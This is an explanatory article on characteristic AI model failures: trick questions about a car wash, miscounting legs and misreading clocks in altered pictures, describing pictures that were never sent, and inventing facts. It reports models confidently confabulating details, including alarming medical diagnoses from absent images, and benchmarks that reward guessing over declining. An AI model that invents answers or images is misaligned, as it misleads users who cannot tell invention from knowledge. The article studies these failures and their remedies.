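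Models often recognised the trap and went along with it anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, but this figure excludes every item the model passed. With those items included, it complied in about 56% of the cases in which it recognised the trap. Similarly, in one reply in Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash but still chose "walk".

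The researchers argue that models have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. For the replies in which four models had noticed a trap but complied anyway, they asked about the fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new replies were correct. But the models had already shown in these cases that they knew the fact, so the result is weak evidence about the items on which a model noticed nothing.

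A prompt that told models to check first whether the task was feasible raised pass rates on SaliTrap considerably. But every SaliTrap item is impossible, so a model that called every request impossible would get a perfect score. Pairing each item with a feasible counterpart, as in CORE-100, would show how much of the gain comes from recognizing impossible tasks rather than from calling more tasks impossible in general.

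### How newer models answer

Some models still failed a version of the car wash question in May 2026, after the researcher Marina Danilevsky had said in IBM's article that the question no longer works because "it's been learned". In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks asked chat products about a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 answered correctly when they were set to adjust the length of their own reasoning. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with reasoning mode off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on.

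The four GPT failures were identical word for word, including the remark that driving "would be more trouble than it's worth". Four separate models sampling at random would be unlikely to produce the same text, so chorrocks suspects that the models share one response path. If so, the four failures should count as one.

Reasoning mode didn't always help. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed with and without it. In April, DeepSeek R1's reasoning reached the right answer but then treated the question as a riddle, and its final answer was "walk". In May it answered correctly. Each of these results comes from a single run, so it has the weakness that Wunderlich's ten-run test exposed.

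Opper's later polls have the same weakness. In a poll of 50 models, 36 of 49 votes were for walking, and when 35 models answered in their own words, 22 advised walking and 12 driving. These totals include many small and old models. Among the newer ones, GPT-5.5 advised walking in three Opper polls and driving in a fourth. In the three polls where it advised walking, Claude Opus 4.8 advised driving in one, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose driving in another, and Claude Opus 4.7 also advised walking in the third.

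The July results for CORE-100 are more reliable, because the scenarios were new and each model answered them seven times. In the scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96% of the time, and GPT-5.4 47% of the time. Nobody seems to have run the pairs on the leading models of late 2026.

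## Counting legs, fingers and clock hands in pictures

Models that advise walking to a car wash receive the whole question, but it is less clear how much of a picture reaches them. When shown a dog with five legs, models usually answer that it has four, and they can count five fingers on a hand with six. They also read analog clocks poorly and sometimes describe a picture when none was sent.

### How a picture reaches a language model

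The program cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A separate network, the *vision encoder*, turns the patches into lists of numbers, which the language model reads alongside the text tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The model resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into 64 rows of 64 patches, 4,096 in total. It then pools these into 256 image tokens, so each token corresponds to an area 56 pixels wide. A thin fifth leg may fall within only a few of these areas, which also contain grass and parts of other legs.

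The language model scores "four" and "five" as possible answers without a separate counting step. It bases these scores on the picture and the question, using weights learned partly from a lot of text about four-legged dogs.

### A fifth leg and a fourth stripe

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered one detail in pictures of familiar things and asked models to count. For the animals, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash generate a side view of each species, then add a leg to it. They checked the results by hand and kept 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also used image generators for the logos, such as an Adidas shoe with four stripes, and drew the flags, boards, illusions and grids with code.

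The questions were neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests often put the false expectation into the question, which made it hard to tell whether the picture or the wording caused the model's error.

The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. The table gives their average results on the main test.

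| Picture | Alteration | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos | Number of stripes, circles or points changed | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
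| Optical illusions | Half of them changed so that the right answer reverses | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The average across the seven rows is 17.05% correct. It drops to about 11% without the illusions, which have yes-or-no questions that a model can get right half the time by guessing. A model can pick up a misleading expectation from the rest of the picture as well as from training. In the grids, the expectation cannot come from training, because the researchers invented the patterns.

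These errors hardly vary from run to run, unlike the answers about the car wash. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times, the most common answer to a question accounted for about 93% of the replies. The models reported an average confidence of 91% but got 18% right.

Prompting models to look more carefully barely improves their accuracy. Adding "Please double-check your answer" raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 19.75%, and an instruction to answer only from what is visible raised it to 18.92%. Telling the models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy on animals from 2.12% to 2.80%. One likely reason is that the model gets no new information. In a design like Gemma's, the encoder processes the picture without reference to the question, so the model has the same image tokens when it is asked again.

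People do much better. Of the 78 volunteers who counted legs on the project's website, those who saw each picture for two seconds got 93.75% of the altered animals right. Those who saw each picture for only 0.2 seconds were right half the time and made the same mistake as the models, giving the usual number of legs, in 34% of cases. The comparison favours people somewhat, because half of their pictures were altered and they could soon learn to expect alterations.

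### Does the detail get lost, or does expectation override it?

The encoder may lose the information about the extra leg before the language model receives anything. Or the language model may receive that information and still give the usual number, much as it may suggest walking because the distance is short, even though the user needs to bring the car.

Vo and colleagues looked for the missing information inside a version of LLaVA-OneVision whose language model has only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. A classifier on the language model's last layer could still tell the animals apart with 89.08% accuracy.

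The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the leg and the language model overrides it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because, according to their recipe, only the five-legged animals were edited, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of editing rather than the leg. A better control would also edit the four-legged animals, for example by changing a tail. The model is also tiny, and it was right only 65.52% of the time at telling four plain rectangles from five. Rectangles don't usually come in fours, so expectation can't explain all of its trouble with counting.

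The larger models provide stronger evidence for expectation. The researchers had avoided naming the objects in their questions. When they named the board game, o4-mini's accuracy on chess pieces fell from 44.10% to 15.62%. The pictures had not changed, so the encoder cannot have caused the extra errors. Printing the name above the picture lowered the five models' average accuracy across all seven tasks from 17.05% to 12.56%.

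Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. The share of usual answers fell by about 41 percentage points, with about half of that drop going to correct answers and the rest to other wrong numbers. For some flags and boards, "removing the background" also meant redrawing the object until it no longer looked familiar, so the experiment changed more than the background.

A hint had a similar effect on o4-mini. The researchers showed it a normal animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labelled, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the usual number only 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. Nearly four out of five replies gave a number that was neither the usual one nor the correct one. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose much more, from 9.52% to 60.81%. o4-mini therefore could not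 count the legs reliably, a problem that its expectation of the usual number had hidden.

If small details get lost, enlarging them should help. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models cropped and magnified views of the altered part. These views improved the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had weak or harmful effects on several open models. Without them, GPT-5's accuracy was 78.3% on ordinary pictures and 46.7% on altered ones. The questions mention the usual fact first, which makes this test harsher in that respect than Vo and colleagues' test.

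Models trained to point at objects do far better on the animals. Moondream 2B, a very small model, counts by listing the coordinates of each object it finds, and it got 74.36% of the leg questions right. Molmo 72B, which can choose whether to point, was right 48.90% of the time overall and 90.11% of the time when it pointed, though it may have pointed mainly on easier pictures. Listing coordinates ties the count to places in the picture, whereas a model that writes the number directly can give the usual number of legs.

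Yang and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 4B produces its answer when shown a hand with six fingers. They replaced parts of the network with approximations whose components are easier to interpret, and followed which components drove the answer. The image encoder's output strongly emphasised that the picture showed a hand. The language model amplified this, and components associated with hands activated the answer "five". The researchers therefore attribute the error to both the image encoder and the language model. Their evidence comes from one small model, and people had to judge by eye what each component represents.

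Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, identify another way counting can fail. They trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of Go boards, up to 49, and characters in text, up to 99. It did both perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero with 50 or more stones, even though it knew the number words from the text task.

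The stones were still detectable inside the network. A classifier that checked each image token for a black stone gave the correct total even for 120 stones. When the researchers erased the internal representations of a few stones, the model's answer dropped by exactly that many, so the model was using this information. The model was also right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when judging whether a board with 50 to 99 stones had as many stones as a text had characters. But it had not learned to turn a large visual quantity into a number word.

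Qwen3-VL 32B showed a similar pattern on smaller boards. Go boards are easier for the encoder than legs, though, because each stone fits exactly into one patch, whereas legs overlap. Counting a dog's legs also involves no unfamiliar numbers. The experiment shows that a model can detect objects and still fail to count them, even when it has no prior expectation about the number.

### Newer models and older tests

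The newest models that Vo and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 averaged 30.72% across the seven tasks, clearly better than the original five models. Most of this gain came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, while on animals it scored 4.76%. There seem to be no published results on these pictures for the leading models of 2026.

*Vision language models are blind* (2024), an earlier test of basic vision, tested whether models could tell if two large circles touch or overlap. The models averaged 86.70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o made mistakes even when the gap between the circles was as wide as their radius.

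In a table of later scores on the whole test, Alibaba's Qwen team lists 75.8% for GPT-5 mini, 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 97% for three Qwen3.5 models. The newest models in the table have nearly solved the test, though these scores can't be compared directly with the 86.70%, which is for the circles alone.

That does not mean they see well in general. Simple shapes are easy to generate in any quantity, so developers can train models on similar pictures. In the same table, Qwen3.5 27B scores 96.9% on this test but only 44.6% or 34.8% on BabyVision, a newer set of simple visual puzzles. (The table gives two BabyVision scores for each Qwen3.5 model.)

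The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that people score close to 100% on BabyVision. The best model answered 20.5% of the questions about counting blocks in a three-dimensional drawing correctly, while people answered all of them correctly. In a table from Alibaba Cloud, Gemini 3 Pro scores 49.7% overall, GPT-5.2 scores 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 14.2%. The company's own Qwen3.5 397B has two scores, 52.3% and 43.3%.

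### Reading a clock

To read a clock with hands, a model must measure two angles and combine them. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute and the hour hand half a degree. At 2:55, the hour hand is at 87.5 degrees, almost on the 3, so someone who takes the nearest numeral as the hour will answer 3:55.

In ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, models must read a clock or recognise that it shows an impossible time. They must also add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle and convert the time to other time zones. Their scores have risen quickly but remain well below people's.

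| Source | Best model | Its accuracy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| ClockBench's own page | Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| AI Index, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 50.1% | 90.1% |

The first row comes from an early report by The Decoder. The last comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The model's name in that row comes from Agarwal's *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (2026), which gives its score as 50.6%. The rows are not strictly comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 13.3% in the early report and 18.9% on ClockBench's page, so the test or the scoring may have changed.

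Reasoning mode did not help some of these models. On ClockBench's page, the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL 235B scores 39.4% and the reasoning version 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scores 32.8%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning 11.1%. If a model misjudges the angle of a hand at the start, reasoning further in words may only build on the error. This is not a general rule, however, since GPT-5.4 later took the lead with reasoning set to high.

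Expectation also affects how models read clocks. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because advertisers often photograph clocks and watches set to that time. The models it examined also favoured multiples of ten when reading instruments in general, and reasoning did not remove this tendency.

But the errors also depend on how the clock looks. The blogger synthsentience, in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, reports that models read a hand almost perfectly when its tip reaches the numerals, and much worse when it stops short. This is why they misread the short hour hand more often than the minute hand. A preference for 10:10 would not produce this difference, so the models must also have trouble reading the hand's direction. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) similarly treats dial reading as a problem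 with the model's internal representation, which should change with the pointer's position but not with the dial's style.

By late 2026, some researchers were using leading models to read clocks. *It's Always 10:10* (2026), a study of clock faces drawn by image generators, had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude models read every face. The models reported where each hand pointed rather than the time, and a classification became final when both readings led to it. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 alongside a separate clock reader called ItsAboutTime. This suggests that the models have become useful for the task, but it doesn't measure their accuracy. The 50% from April is still the latest ClockBench result that compares the best model with people.

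### Describing a picture that nobody sent

The influence of expectation is easiest to see when there is no picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote questions about pictures in 20 categories and sent them without the pictures. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, when they should have said that no picture had arrived. With extra instructions of the kind developers often use in tests, most models described such details 90–100% of the time.

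These descriptions are confabulations, and some include details as specific as car number plates and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. It sometimes replied that the image was normal or that it could not make a diagnosis, but overall it named a disease more often. Melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most frequent diagnoses. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

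Models can also do well on visual benchmarks without the pictures. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models only the questions from six benchmarks, and the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio somewhat understates how much the models depend on pictures, because it includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 60% with pictures would keep 42% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

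The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it cannot process images, its score has to come from patterns in the questions and answers. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the X-rays.

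*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that models describe absent pictures because their training examples always include a matching picture, so nothing penalises them for doing so. When the question alone reveals the answer, a model that ignores the picture also does almost as well in training as one that uses it. Across the paper's ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models could answer 46.1% of the questions without the picture.

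The paper also suggests why the invented scans show disease. A model without a picture invents the kind that usually accompanies such a question, and people tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) found that answering without an image leaves a detectable trace in a model's internal state, so a program with access to that state might be able to warn the user that the model is inventing its answer. Users of commercial models have no such access, but they can ask the same question without the picture and see whether the answer changes. The named models in Asadi and colleagues' test are from 2025, and comparable rates for the leading models of late 2026 do not seem to be public.

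## A stranger's birthday: invented answers to factual questions

When a model doesn't know a fact, the user usually can't tell an invented answer from a real one. The user also can't fix the problem by resending something, as they could with a picture that failed to upload.

OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination begins with such a question. The researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which dates from 2001. Each model invented a different title, and they dated it to 2002, 2005 and 2007. (In its summary for general readers, OpenAI describes a single chatbot that gave three wrong answers to both questions. The paper documents this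 only for the birthday.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add an example from November 2025 in the Nature version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three models what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered wrongly. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

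Their theory has two parts. Pretraining makes some invented answers unavoidable, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward models for guessing.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, while the other half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are *E* plausible falsehoods, the model "accepts" each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*. With *V* valid statements, the theorem is

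error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − *V*/*E* − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of the test that it gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text.

Suppose a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all. This is correct for every false date and wrong for the true one, and since true statements make up half the test, the misjudgement rate is one half. The model accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The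 model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

In the proof, when a calibrated model gives a true statement too little probability, nearly all of the rest goes to false statements that look just as plausible.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. Suppose the source gives a date in 80% of cases and says that the date is unknown in the other 20%. A model that always declines has a δ of 0.8, and the lower limit on its error rate disappears. But pretraining discourages this behaviour because it penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. A model that declined too often would improve its training score by moving probability back to dates.

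OpenAI supports this with measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model was well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. The theorem's limit therefore applies to calibrated base models, which have only been through pretraining, and not to chat models.

### Facts that appear only once

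How often a model misjudges depends on the type of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a model can't infer one person's birthday from another's. Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate for such arbitrary facts with a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose someone has read 100 mentions of birthdays, and 20 of them concern people whose birthday came up only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further mentions will concern people whose birthday has not come up at all. A calibrated base model will produce dates for these people too, so it should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate this rate, because the errors come from birthdays the model never saw.

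The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With *s* as the share of training examples whose fact appears only once and *N* as the number of examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If *s* is 20%, *E* is 364 and the model is perfectly calibrated, the minimum error rate is about 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million. The familiar 20% therefore applies to a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to *s*, so the estimate is nearly exact in this idealised setting.

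This fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears in the training text many times. But counting one-off facts explains invented references less well than invented birthdays. Books and articles appear in many catalogues, reading lists and web pages, so few should be one-off facts, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues plausibly suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

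The theorem also assumes error-free training text. False statements in real text, such as people's claims to remember a seahorse emoji, add to the model's errors.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday therefore scores better on average than declining, since the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give that answer less credit than a fair answer that contains some invented facts.

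Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect a score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so guessing raises the expected score only above the threshold. With *t* at 0.75, an error loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) Answering gains an average of 0.6 points when the model is 90% confident, gains nothing at 75%, and loses 0.6 points at 60%.

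The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports nearly equal accuracy for o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, but very different numbers of errors.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
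| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

With either penalty, a model that declined every question would beat both.

When Kalai and colleagues repeated the test, they also told the models that there was no penalty for errors and that they should guess. The newer model then declined 1.5% of the questions, down from 63.2%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, while its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, which suggests that the model had mostly been right to decline.

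### Does the scoring change which models developers choose?

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal in February 2026 on four models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They used a safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges that its answers disagree. The error rates below come from subtracting the penalised scores from the accuracies, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
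|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty from 0 to 9.

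The result for a penalty of zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the gain in accuracy does not come from declining. Declining is pointless at that penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, and this choice produced the gain. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They were overconfident even though the question stated the penalty for an error.

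The experiment also didn't train any models. It shows which technique a scoring rule favours, but not how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Developers can train for other goals, and some models already decline to answer often, even though this lowers their accuracy.

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025) that users would leave a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions, and that estimating confidence well takes extra computing time. Xing is right about the computing time, since the two-answer safeguard needs three calls to the model instead of one. But the 30% figure is doubtful because benchmarks consist of questions chosen to be hard, and a model that declines half of them may decline very few of the questions people normally ask. Many chat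 products can also search the web when the model doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state how much an error would matter to them, so a test that states this is less realistic. They add that sorting every reply into right, wrong or declined leaves no category for a useful answer such as "I would guess the 1890s".

Some benchmarks require a model to give its confidence along with its answer. Measuring calibration this way doesn't replace counting errors, because a model that answers every question wrongly is perfectly calibrated if it reports 0% confidence each time.

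### What the current scores measure

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed wrong answers from the key and many near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The models were tested without search, but they scored almost perfectly when given tools such as search.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or did not commit |
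|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |

Claude Opus 4's overall accuracy was far lower than GPT-5's, but when it did answer, it was right 54.1% of the time, about as often as GPT-5 (53.8%). With a penalty of 3 points per error, Claude Opus 4 would have had the best score of the four models.

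Later results for this test mostly report accuracy alone. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not say how many of the remaining questions were answered wrongly and how many were declined. The research organisation Epoch AI has told models since August 2026 that "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asked for their best guess, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so their accuracies were hard to compare. With it, models declined fewer than 1% of questions on average. The test is now a fairer measure of factual knowledge, but it no longer shows whether models decline questions they can't answer correctly.

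*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does measure this. Models answer 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, after being told that declining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 per error. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

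The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer fully correctly. These also include questions it declined to answer or got partly correct. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the revised version, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The other figures in this table are derived from the published accuracies and scores, except for GPT-5's, which are derived from its hallucination rate.

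| Model and period | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, first half of 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, before the revision | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, revised test | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The best models now give far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 did, mainly because they have learned more facts. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's lead mostly to higher accuracy and noted that accuracy tends to rise with model size. But when Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer more than half the time.

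Some models have become much better at declining to answer when they don't know. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for that model, while Artificial Analysis now measures 4% for two versions of Gemini 4. But a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, which it could have achieved by declining to answer almost every question it didn't know the answer to.

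Training on the published questions does not seem to explain the progress. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private, and across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. The newer model gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

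### A name that seems familiar

These scores measure how often a model declines to answer, but not why. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the cause inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing its answers (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Their method was much the same as the one Yang and colleagues used for the six-fingered hand.

The researchers found a group of components, active by default when a user asks a question, that push the model toward answering that it doesn't know. Other components respond to familiar names and suppress this default. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, these components respond to his name, and the model answers "basketball". Michael Batkin is an invented name, so nothing suppresses the default and the model declines to answer.

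The researchers then activated the "known answer" components during the question about Batkin. The model, which had previously declined to answer, now said that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the question stayed the same and only the internal signal changed.

This mechanism may explain why a model invents answers about people it knows only slightly. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Its components for familiar names had apparently suppressed its default of declining to answer, although it could not recall a suitable paper. Kalai's birthday may be a similar case, since he is a well-known researcher whose name appears in many papers that don't give his date of birth. But nobody has traced how the model produced that answer, and the model was DeepSeek, not Claude.

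In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found something similar in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They identified internal directions that distinguish known from unknown athletes, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat model refuse questions about known entities, and strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about things that don't exist.

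They had found these directions in the base model, before post-training, yet the directions also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining already teaches a model to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that post-training connects this ability to declining to answer. It also adds to Kalai and colleagues' account that a model can have a usable signal that it lacks an answer, but that this signal tracks whether the model knows the name rather than the fact the user is asking about.

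Both studies used models that are now old. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Asking the same question ten times

DeepSeek gave three different dates for one birthday, a warning sign that a user can see without access to the model's internals. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar and colleagues (2024), presents a way to measure this kind of inconsistency.

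The program asks the question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if, according to a language model, each implies the other. The *semantic entropy* is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all groups, where *p* is the share of answers in a group. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings.

Suppose a model gives these ten answers to each of two questions (the answers are invented).

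| | Einstein's birthday | A stranger's birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Five different wordings of "14 March", twice each | "3 July" twice, "July 3rd" twice, "15 June" three times, "1 January" three times |
| Entropy if every wording counts separately | 1.61 | 1.37 |
| Groups by meaning | One group of 10 | Groups of 4, 3 and 3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.09 |

If every wording counts separately, the model seems less certain about Einstein than about the stranger. Grouping by meaning corrects this.

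Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given one right and one wrong answer, it rated the wrong one as more uncertain about 79% of the time, compared with about 69% for entropy over wordings and 50% for guessing. The method is useful but far from reliable at detecting wrong answers, and the models tested were from 2023.

Later versions of the method use less computation or draw finer distinctions between answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state, so the model has to generate only one answer. This requires access to the network and is usually somewhat less accurate than sampling many answers. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024), by Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, measures how similar two answers are, not just whether they mean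 the same thing, so "Early June" and "15 June" count as closer than "15 June" and "1 January".

None of these methods detects an error that a model repeats every time. The most common answers about five-legged animals and four-striped shoes hardly varied from run to run, so their semantic entropy would be close to zero. The two-answer safeguard gives a rough idea of how common such errors are on factual questions. It missed about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's because the model judged its two answers to be consistent. Some of those judgements may have been wrong.

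### Explaining idioms that don't exist

The questions in SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience all have right answers, but in April 2025 users found that Google's AI Overviews also answered questions that have none. When they typed an invented saying followed by the word "meaning", the overview often contained an explanation of it as if it were real. *"You Can't Lick a Badger Twice"* (Wired, 2025) reported the best-known example, in which the overview gave the meaning of the title phrase as "you can't trick someone again after fooling them once".

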